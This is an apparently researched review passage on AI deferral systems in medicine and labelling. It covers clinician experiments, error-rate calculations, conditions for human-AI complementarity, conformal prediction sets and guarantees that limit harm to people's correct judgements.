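A deferral rule trained on old diagnoses relies on the same substitution. Those diagnoses can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to the AI, since people's accuracy changes even within a working day, as Mou and colleagues stress. But the assumption can fail on the first day of use if a message about deferral changes how people decide.

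### Clinicians who learn that the AI has deferred

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician made treatment decisions for nine written cases, drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them. The clinicians therefore decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three causes, respectively.

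The clinicians had no AI help on the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a model's score for every condition and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. They used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. Of the model's 135 predictions, they withheld 28, about nine in ten of which were wrong. A real deferral rule could not select this well, so poor selection does not explain the errors clinicians made when the model deferred.

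The table shows the clinicians' decisions on those 28 predictions. The rates of unneeded treatment cover only patients without the condition, and the rates of missed treatment cover only patients with it.

| Outcome | No AI | AI output shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
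| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Deferral brought unneeded treatments back to baseline, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, while the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome that Jabbour and colleagues preregistered, recovered almost completely. The study is therefore better evidence that deferral changes the kind of errors people make than that it increases their number. That change matters because undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

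Only the comparison between the two groups with AI was randomised. Every clinician treated the cases without AI first, so the order may have contributed to the differences from the baseline. Tiredness alone is unlikely to explain those differences, since it would probably have increased unneeded treatments too.

Some clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this by making everyone in the deferral group confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Another possible cause is that the scores the model still showed for the other conditions drew attention away from the one it left out.

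The share of treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher under deferral than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and 2 points higher among those who had. The increase was 11 points for physicians and 10 for clinicians with shorter training, such as nurse practitioners. These comparisons are exploratory, and the study was too small to test them. The clinicians with AI experience were also older and more often physicians, so their smaller increase does not show that practice with AI solves the problem.

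### Wildlife photographs

An older experiment found that a message about deferral helped. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that the AI system had deferred, 20 with each of four kinds of message.

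| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| Average of the two messages with the AI's prediction | 57.8% |
| Average of the two messages without the AI's prediction | 60.2% |

Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message about deferral led people to expect a difficult photograph and look more carefully. Showing the prediction reduced accuracy on average, even though the researchers chose photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. Without the message about deferral, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it classified correctly, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers.

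The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. The wildlife system deferred the whole decision, whereas the medical one withheld some predictions and showed others. People doing an online task may also have more room to concentrate harder than clinicians do. The baselines differ too. People who saw a photograph without a message knew they were working with an AI system, and they may have taken the missing message to mean that the AI was confident. The 3.5-point gain is therefore the difference between two ways of presenting a deferred case, not between deferral and having no AI. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result holds for other data, uses or levels of expertise.

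The experiment also shows why a person's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. Individual volunteers who had labelled the full collection agreed with the consensus on 96.1% of photographs. The participants in the experiment were different people, but their accuracy of 58.4% on selected deferred photographs suggests how much harder such cases can be. A hospital with an archive can at least look up how accurate people were on the cases its rule would defer.

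### The effect on the system error rate

Suppose the radiologists in the earlier example respond differently to a deferral, and their error rate on the 400 deferred scans rises from 15% to 20% as a result. The system error rate then rises from 9% to 11%, just as it does when they are tired. A guarantee about automated cases remains true, because the model still makes 30 errors on the 600 automated scans.

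The system error rate changes by the share of cases deferred times the change in the human error rate, here 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points. If the hospital had promised a system error rate of at most 10%, the radiologists could make no more than 70 errors on the deferred scans, a rate of 17.5%. If their accuracy on those scans fell by 7 points, as treatment accuracy did in the medical experiment, the system error rate would be 11.8%. If it rose by 3.5 points, as in the wildlife experiment, the system error rate would be 7.6%. These effects may not carry over to radiology, but they show how far a system error rate calculated from old readings could be off in either direction.

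The system's error rate can also stay the same while the mix of errors becomes more harmful. Suppose the radiologists still make 60 errors, but missed diseases rise from 20 to 40 and false alarms fall from 40 to 20. The system error rate stays at 9%. If the hospital counts a false alarm as one unit of harm and a missed disease as five, the harm from these errors rises from 140 to 220 units. A hospital concerned about missed disease needs a separate limit on it that covers the radiologists' decisions as well as the model's.

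If radiologists respond differently when they work with AI, the system can also defer the wrong cases, because a rule trained on the archive relies on how accurate they were without AI. A decline in their accuracy over the day can have the same effect.

### A caseload of harder cases

Deferral also changes the mix of cases people see. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, warn that if AI systems report the normal X-rays, radiologists may be left with mostly subtle or complex ones, which could increase fatigue and errors. They also worry that radiologists who rarely see normal X-rays will become less sure of what normal looks like. *Radiologist burnout* makes the same point about breast screening, where many normal images in a row help radiologists recalibrate. Neither article measures the size of the effect.

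Removing the easy cases saves less time than their number suggests. In a German breast-screening programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an AI system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these and 67 seconds on each of the others. Automating all the normal-tagged examinations would therefore save about 43% of the reading time and leave radiologists with only the slower cases.

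The German researchers also calculated that if radiologists had not read the normal-tagged examinations, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group. But the calculation uses decisions that radiologists made while also reading the normal-tagged examinations. It assumes that they would have decided the remaining cases the same way if they had read only those.

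Experiments on labelling suggest that people might not decide deferred cases as well as the guarantee assumes. People tend to miss things that are rare and raise false alarms about things that are common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), miss rates fell and false-alarm rates rose as the share of positive cases increased. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 scans show disease, and the deferral rule automates 600 scans that include only 10 of these. Radiologists then read the other 400, of which 90 show disease, so the share of diseased scans in their caseload rises from 10% to 22.5%. The prevalence effect alone should lead them to miss fewer diseases and raise more false alarms than in the archive. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians shifted the opposite way, towards missed treatments, so no simple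 correction to the old readings covers both effects.

In the labelling experiments, combining several people's answers reduced most error rates, but not those that were already above 50% for individuals. If three people each have a 60% chance of missing a case, and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses it about 65% of the time.

Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, mixed case lists or randomly allocating normal X-rays. Having people read randomly chosen automated cases would also audit the model, but restoring the old mix would mean doing much of the work that automation had saved. In the example, adding 60 automated scans would lower the share of diseased scans only from 22.5% to 19.8%. Lowering it to 15% would take 225, more than a third of all the automated scans.

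A stricter threshold can also increase total errors by adding to the radiologists' workload. Suppose the hospital defers 100 more scans, on which the model would have made 10 errors and the radiologists make 6. If the extra work doesn't affect the radiologists' accuracy, the system error rate falls from 9% to 8.6%. But if it raises their error rate by 2 percentage points on all 500 deferred scans, they make 10 more errors and the system error rate rises to 9.6%, even though the error rate on automated scans falls from 5% to 4%. The proof of the ideal deferral rule assumes that the choice on one scan does not affect the errors on any other, which is false when radiologists have limited time and attention.

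### Effects that build up with use

Deferral can change how people treat the AI's later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions. They then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

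Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53.3% switched after experiencing abstention, compared with 38.2% of those who had always received advice. Among the others, 68.1% switched after experiencing abstention and 73.4% after always receiving advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect on the self-rated experts to the lower mental burden this group reported, but in their analysis the lower burden accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment did not test what happens when more willing users receive bad advice.

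These results matter most for systems that advise people on some cases and abstain on others. In such systems, a person's decision depends on both the current case and how often the AI abstained before. Past decisions made without AI contain no information about the effect of earlier abstentions, and reordering the cases would change the outcomes.

People's unaided skills may change too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their centres introduced an AI detection tool and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in patients could also explain the drop.

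A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after the use of a detection tool. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. Given the uncertainty in these figures, the true rate could have fallen by about 5 percentage points, slightly less than the 6 points seen in Poland. Both studies tested tools that assist on every case. A deferral system may affect skills differently, because people continue to decide the deferred cases but stop practising on the others.

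### What clinicians expect of a threshold

Clinicians want a deferral threshold even where few of them support automation. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about AI systems that prescribe drugs without a clinician's approval. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, and was at most about 5% for any new prescription.

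In the survey, 67.4% of the clinicians chose the answer that they would not permit AI prescribing without a mechanism that sends low-confidence cases to a clinician. The question had no option for rejecting AI prescribing under any conditions, so some who chose this answer may oppose it even with the mechanism. Compared with a system that never defers, the clinicians rated one with calibrated confidence as safer and one with uncalibrated confidence as less safe. They disagreed about who should set the threshold for deferral, though only 5.3% chose the AI company.

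They also wanted different information depending on the reason for the deferral.

| Reason for low confidence | Show competing options with confidence values | Show only the patient's data |
|---|---|---|
| Several drugs are defensible | 71.0% | 15.3% |
| The training data contain few similar patients | 36.9% | 46.9% |

Clinicians may not be most accurate with the display they prefer. The wildlife experiment suggests caution about showing predictions on ambiguous cases, although it tested showing a single prediction, not a list of options. A hospital can test different displays before choosing one. The survey's respondents came mostly from one university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues did not ask them what error rate they would accept.

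### What a trial must measure

To state a guarantee for the whole system, a hospital needs decisions that people made while the deferral system was running, with the same message, workload and mix of cases as in later use. It also needs the correct diagnosis for each of these cases and for a random sample of automated cases, from a source other than the reader being checked. A comparison group without AI would show whether deferral changed people's decisions, but the guarantee requires only the error rate of the system in use.

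The calculation is then the same as for automated cases. Each case has a loss of one if whoever decided it was wrong, and zero otherwise. If a trial of 1,000 independent cases has 90 errors, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 12.4% on the system's error rate with 90% confidence.

However, cases read by the same person are not independent. If five radiologists each read 80 deferred scans, and errors by the same radiologist have a correlation of 0.05, a standard formula for clustered data gives a variance for their estimated error rate that is 1 + 79 × 0.05 = 4.95 times as large as for independent scans. The 400 scans then provide about as much information as 81 independent ones, and the margin of error more than doubles. A trial with more radiologists and fewer scans for each would be more informative.

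The hospital must also choose the threshold before the trial. With automated cases, it can test many thresholds on one calibration set, because the model's answer to a scan does not depend on the threshold. A radiologist's answer may depend on it, because a stricter threshold means more work and a different mix of scans. A trial therefore supports a guarantee only at the threshold it used. Its error rate may also no longer apply if the hospital changes the message that accompanies a deferral.

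A Spanish breast-screening trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot comes closer to this design than a calculation from old readings does. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy labelled 19,917 low-risk examinations as normal without human review, and radiologists double-read the other 11,384 with AI support. This reduced readings by 63.6%. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the share of women called back for further tests rose by nearly as much. The increase in callbacks fits the prevalence effect, but the AI support could also have caused it. Detection and callback rates do not give a system error rate, which would also have to include the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

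## Does deferral make people and AI together better than the better of the two?

Complementarity means that people and AI together make fewer errors than either would alone. A deferral system can meet its limit on automated errors without achieving this. In the scan example, the model makes 30 errors on the 600 automated scans and the radiologists make 60 on the 400 deferred ones, for a total of 90. Suppose the radiologists would have made 20 errors on the automated scans, and the model 100 on the deferred ones. The radiologists alone would then have made 80 errors and the model alone 130, so the combined system does better than the model but worse than the radiologists.

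| Who decides | Errors on 600 automated scans | Errors on 400 deferred scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Radiologists alone | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Deferral system | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The AI is wrong on 5% of the cases it handles itself, so it meets a 5% limit on that error rate. But the AI and radiologists together are wrong on 9% of scans, while radiologists alone are wrong on 8%.

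### The condition for complementarity

The system and the radiologists alone make the same 60 errors on the deferred scans, so only the automated scans can separate them. Likewise, only the deferred scans can separate the system from the model alone. Writing E for the number of errors, the system therefore beats both if and only if

$$E_{\text{model}}(\text{automated}) < E_{\text{person}}(\text{automated}) \quad\text{and}\quad E_{\text{person}}(\text{deferred}) < E_{\text{model}}(\text{deferred}).$$

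In the example, the second condition holds because 60 is less than 100, but the first fails because 30 is more than 20. The radiologists' error rate on the automated scans is 3.3%, so a 5% limit is too loose to ensure complementarity. Lowering the limit to 3.3% might not be enough, because a stricter threshold usually leaves easier scans in the automated group, and the radiologists make fewer errors on those too.

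With no penalty for deferring, the ideal deferral rule never does worse than the person or the AI alone, because it gives each scan to whichever is less likely to be wrong. A learned rule doesn't have this guarantee. A hospital might still trade some accuracy for time, accepting ten extra errors per 1,000 scans in return for 600 fewer readings.

A hospital can test both conditions on archived scans if the archive contains the model's and a radiologist's answers to each one. Suppose a better model makes 10 errors on the 600 automated scans and the radiologists make 20. If they are both wrong on 5 of these scans, the model alone is wrong on 5 and the radiologists alone on 15. If the model and the radiologists were equally likely to be wrong on the scans where only one of them erred, a split at least this favourable to the model would occur 2.1% of the time, so the first condition passes a test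 at 95% confidence. The hospital then runs the same test on the deferred scans. If both tests pass, it can claim complementarity at 95% confidence. It doesn't need to correct for testing twice, because the claim can be wrong only if a false condition passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The cases must be independent, the threshold must be fixed beforehand, and the radiologists must decide as they did in the archive.

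### Most experiments test advice

In the largest body of evidence on complementarity, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effects measured in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each combination with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better on average. Hedges' g, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64.

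This result is weak evidence about deferral, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI. Only three experiments, with four effects, divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists gave feedback to an AI system, which then produced the assessment. In another, people edited summaries written by an AI. The third tested case-by-case deferral. Its model classified an image itself if it was more confident than it predicted a person would be, and otherwise passed the image to a person. The combined system was 84% accurate, compared with 75% for the model alone and 67% for people alone. The average effect across the three experiments was 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

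The meta-analysis helps explain when advice fails. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were the better of the two, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. People classified 55% of fake and genuine hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its predictions. They classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with help.

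The researchers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People who receive AI advice decide case by case whether to use their own answer or the AI's. A learned deferral rule makes that decision for them, which should help most when they make it badly. However, the difference between the two groups of experiments is a correlation, and the effects varied widely for reasons the meta-analysis could not fully explain.

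One possible reason is that few experiments let people learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. The typical study had 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

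| Conditions | Effect without feedback | Effect with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 |

The difference between conditions with and without feedback was 0.34 overall, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Among conditions with explanations it was 0.60, with an interval starting at zero. An explanation may mislead people until they can check it against the correct answer. But no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, and only 24 effects combined feedback with explanations, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. The difference had the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the original meta-analysis's other factors, one at a time. In a hospital, giving this feedback would require the correct diagnosis soon after each decision, as adaptive thresholds do.

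### Why good advice may not help radiologists

Experts can also fail to benefit from a strong model. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators of hundreds of radiologists. The AI alone outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, but radiologists with access to it did about as well on average as those without it.

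The radiologists responded to the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although both were often based on the same information. Suppose a tumour and a harmless cause are equally likely before anyone reads the scan, and a shadow makes a tumour three times as likely as the harmless cause. The radiologist and the model each estimate a 75% probability of a tumour from that shadow. If the radiologist counts the model's estimate as independent evidence, the odds become 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. The correct probability is still 75%, because both estimates are based on the same shadow. According to Wharton Human AI Research, this double-counting worsened performance when the AI was uncertain.

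Deferral can avoid the problem if the radiologist reads deferred scans without seeing the model's prediction. Moehring similarly suggests automating decisions where the AI is highly confident and directing people's attention to the harder ones. He also notes that a slightly weaker model can help a person more if it uses information that the person lacks.

Deferral may also reduce an incentive problem that the economist Gérard Cachon raises in the same discussion. As an AI gets better, people who check all its output find fewer errors, and motivating them to check carefully becomes more expensive. Under a good deferral rule, people see the cases the model is most likely to get wrong, so their effort makes a difference more often. The problem remains for audits of automated cases.

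### Choosing between answers, or combining them

CoDoC (Dvijotham and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2023) was an early attempt to build medical deferral around complementarity. It was evaluated on past cases, which lets researchers compare the AI and the clinicians on both automated and deferred cases, as both halves of the condition require. But like other calculations from old readings, the evaluation assumes that deferral leaves clinicians' decisions unchanged. Even on that assumption, deferral doesn't always help. In Sun and colleagues' chest X-ray study, no rule for choosing between the AI and an unassisted radiologist beat the AI alone.

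*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much could be gained by combining people and AI, and how much of that gain current methods achieve. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, on 3,957 questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. It took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer, which was correct on 62.5% of questions, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet.

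A perfect router would pick the correct answer whenever either party had it. Its gain over the person is the share of questions that only the model gets right, and its gain over the model is the share that only the person gets right. The gain over the better of the two is therefore

$$\min\{P(\text{only the person is right}),\; P(\text{only the model is right})\}.$$

The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and Sonnet was right and the raters wrong on 15.5%. A perfect router, which always chose the correct answer when either had it, would therefore reach 78.0% accuracy, 12.7 points above Sonnet alone. A real router cannot reach this, because nobody can always tell in advance which answer is correct. But this ceiling shows that combining two parties with similar accuracy can potentially add a lot. Pairing a person with a model gave a higher ceiling than pairing Sonnet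 with Google's Gemini, because the two models more often made the same mistakes.

The routers achieved almost none of this. Some chose whichever party was more confident, others chose the person when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and others used both confidences to predict who would be right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they used test results to pick the best router for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better party alone. A router picked in advance would probably do worse. The main obstacle was that confidence predicted correctness only weakly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's 0.68 and agreement among the raters 0.64.

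A router could gain less when people saw the AI's suggestions first. Without help, the raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons, they were right on only 20.6%. This lowered the largest possible gain from 12.7 to about 7 percentage points. The raters' overall accuracy barely changed, because they did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. The comparison was not randomised, and the researchers had chosen tasks that are hard for current models. In earlier work they cite, people relied on AI more appropriately after seeing search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

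Combining everyone's answers is another way to benefit when people and AI make different errors. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases and over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five AI models. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average. Adding one model to a human group, or one person to a group of models, improved accuracy, and groups with several of each did best. When the AI models failed, people often knew the correct diagnosis.

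The researchers simulated these groups from existing diagnoses, so the members could not influence one another. A live group that discusses its cases could lose some of this independence. The method also requires human answers to every case, whereas a deferral system saves human time by automating some. The method could suit the deferred cases, if a hospital can afford several readers for them.

### Showing a prediction set

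A system can also avoid the all-or-nothing choice by giving the person a conformal prediction set, whose size indicates how uncertain the model is.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying emotions in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers and 50 saw conformal sets. Both kinds of list contained the correct answer about equally often, so any difference between those two groups came from the varying length of the conformal sets. On all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with the top three answers. Response times showed no consistent pattern.

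Only the photograph task showed complementarity. The model's top answer was right 83.3% of the time on that task. People without help were already more accurate than that, and seeing the conformal sets made them more accurate still. On the other two tasks, the model alone was more accurate than the people it assisted. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people who saw its sets. These results match the pattern in the meta-analysis, even though participants had 20 practice examples and saw the correct answer after every trial.

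The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, and those are the cases that the one-answer rule would automate. On a task where the model is better than people, sending those cases to a person may only add errors. Larger sets leave more for the person to decide, but people working without help were also less accurate on those cases.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, randomly assigned 600 people to one of four displays and had each person label 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of the photographs were unfamiliar images, with heavy blur, snow or frost that was absent from the calibration images. The table shows accuracy on the unfamiliar images that were hard for the model.

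| Average set size | No AI | Top answer | Top ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The first column shows how accurate people would be if the system deferred without showing any AI output. Showing people sets of about 30 labels nearly doubled their accuracy, even though the model's top answer was wrong on all of these images. When the sets had about 91 labels, people did just as well without them, so deferring without AI output would have saved them from reading the list. In both groups, people shown only the top answer were less accurate than people with no AI. But on easy unfamiliar images, people were more accurate with the top answer (89.6%) than with the set (79.5%).

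A deferral system could not simply switch displays according to this pattern. Zhang and colleagues separated hard images from easy ones by how much probability the model gave to the correct label, but nobody knows the correct label when the system is in use. Their sets also contained the correct label for nine in ten of the hard unfamiliar images, even though exchangeability no longer held. A change that made the sets miss the correct label more often could make them misleading.

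Over all 16 images, people with prediction sets were 66% accurate, compared with 41% for people without AI. The model's top answer was right on about 57.5% of the mix of images that participants saw. People with any of the three displays beat both the model and unassisted people, which is unusual for tasks on which the AI is better than people alone. The researchers deliberately chose hard images for half of the set, so the result may not hold for an ordinary mix of photographs.

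Some systems go further and require people to choose from the set. The person's accuracy then cannot exceed the set's coverage, because every permitted choice is wrong when the set omits the right answer. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extends this idea by using the set to pick which experts vote on a case. In simulations based on real labels, this worked better than picking experts at random. The method assumes that the experts err independently, and it requires information about which answers each expert tends to confuse.

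### Limiting harm to correct judgements

None of these experiments offers a guarantee that the AI will leave a person's correct judgement intact. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, define one. The person first proposes a set H of possible answers, which may contain just one. The system then removes unlikely answers from H and adds likely ones that the person left out, producing a final set C. If Y is the correct answer, the two requirements are

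$$P(Y \notin C \mid Y \in H) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad P(Y \in C \mid Y \notin H) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The first limits what the paper calls counterfactual harm, the share of the person's correct proposals that the system spoils. The second sets a minimum for how many of the answers the person missed the system recovers. The paper calls this "complementarity", but it is different from doing better than both the person and the AI.

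The smallest sets that satisfy both requirements use one score and two thresholds, one for answers the person proposed and one for all other answers. The system calibrates the first threshold on past cases in which the person's set contained the correct answer, and the second on past cases in which it didn't. As with other group-wise coverage, past and new cases must be exchangeable, including in how people form their proposals.

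Together, the requirements can still permit a loss. If h is the share of cases in which the person's set contains the correct answer, the system may spoil εh of all cases and must recover (1 − δ)(1 − h). The guarantee ensures a net gain in coverage only if

$$(1-\delta)(1-h) > \varepsilon h.$$

Suppose the radiologists alone propose the correct diagnosis for 920 of 1,000 scans. With a harm limit of 5%, the system may lose the correct diagnosis in up to 46 of these. If it loses all 46 but recovers 70% of the 80 that the radiologists missed, or 56, the net gain is 10. If it recovers only half, or 40, the final sets may contain the correct diagnosis less often than the radiologists' proposals. The harm limit has to be stricter when the person is more accurate.

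The gain is larger when human judgements are weaker. On very noisy photographs, the label that most people chose was correct 72% of the time. With a harm limit of 5% and a recovery rate of 70%, the final sets contained the correct label 88% of the time and had 1.36 labels on average. The model's own sets averaged 1.48 labels at the same coverage. But the human proposals came from existing labels, and in other tests from a rule-based diagnosis program or from the true value with added noise. Nobody saw the final sets and chose an answer from them, so the results concern coverage and set size, not the accuracy of decisions.

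People may also change their proposals once they know the system will correct them, which breaks exchangeability. The paper's second version therefore adjusts the two thresholds after each case, much as adaptive conformal inference does. It makes no assumption about how people behave, but it requires the correct answer after every case, and its limits hold only as long-run averages.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this second version to conversations in which the person and the AI exchange proposals several times. The user defines harm, for example as the AI's set omitting a correct answer that the person has just proposed, or one that the person has proposed in two rounds running. The share of cases with a harm error can exceed ε only by the same shrinking margin as with adaptive deferral thresholds, which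 is 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases with a step of 0.1. The same holds for failures to recover a missed answer, with δ in place of ε. The only assumption added to the 2025 version's is a mild condition on how the user's definitions treat later rounds.

These error shares are fractions of all cases, while the 2025 guarantees limit errors as a fraction of only the cases the person got right, or only the cases the person got wrong. Using all cases makes a recovery target easier to meet. For example, radiologists who miss 8% of diagnoses would satisfy an 8% limit on unrecovered answers even if the AI never helped them.

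The multi-round paper also includes an experiment with 50 people and 1,000 interactions. Participants saw an image for one second, guessed the number of shapes as a range of three integers, and revised the range after seeing the AI's set. In one group, people whose first range contained the correct number dropped it 35.3% of the time when the AI's set left it out, and 5.1% of the time when the set included it. In another group, people whose first range missed the correct number added it 35.8% of the time when the AI's set contained it, and 6.4% of the time when it did not. Some of these differences may arise because the AI errs on harder images. However, people were randomly assigned to stricter or looser limits, and those with a stricter harm limit dropped fewer correct answers.

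The sets therefore influence people's final choices, but the guarantee does not cover those choices. Most participants who had missed the correct number did not find it even when the AI's set contained it. An abandonment rate of 5.1% would also matter for accurate experts such as the radiologists, who would lose 47 of their 920 correct diagnoses, about as many as the 5% harm limit allows the system to spoil. Counting shapes is a poor model of radiology, so a hospital would have to measure these rates with its own readers.
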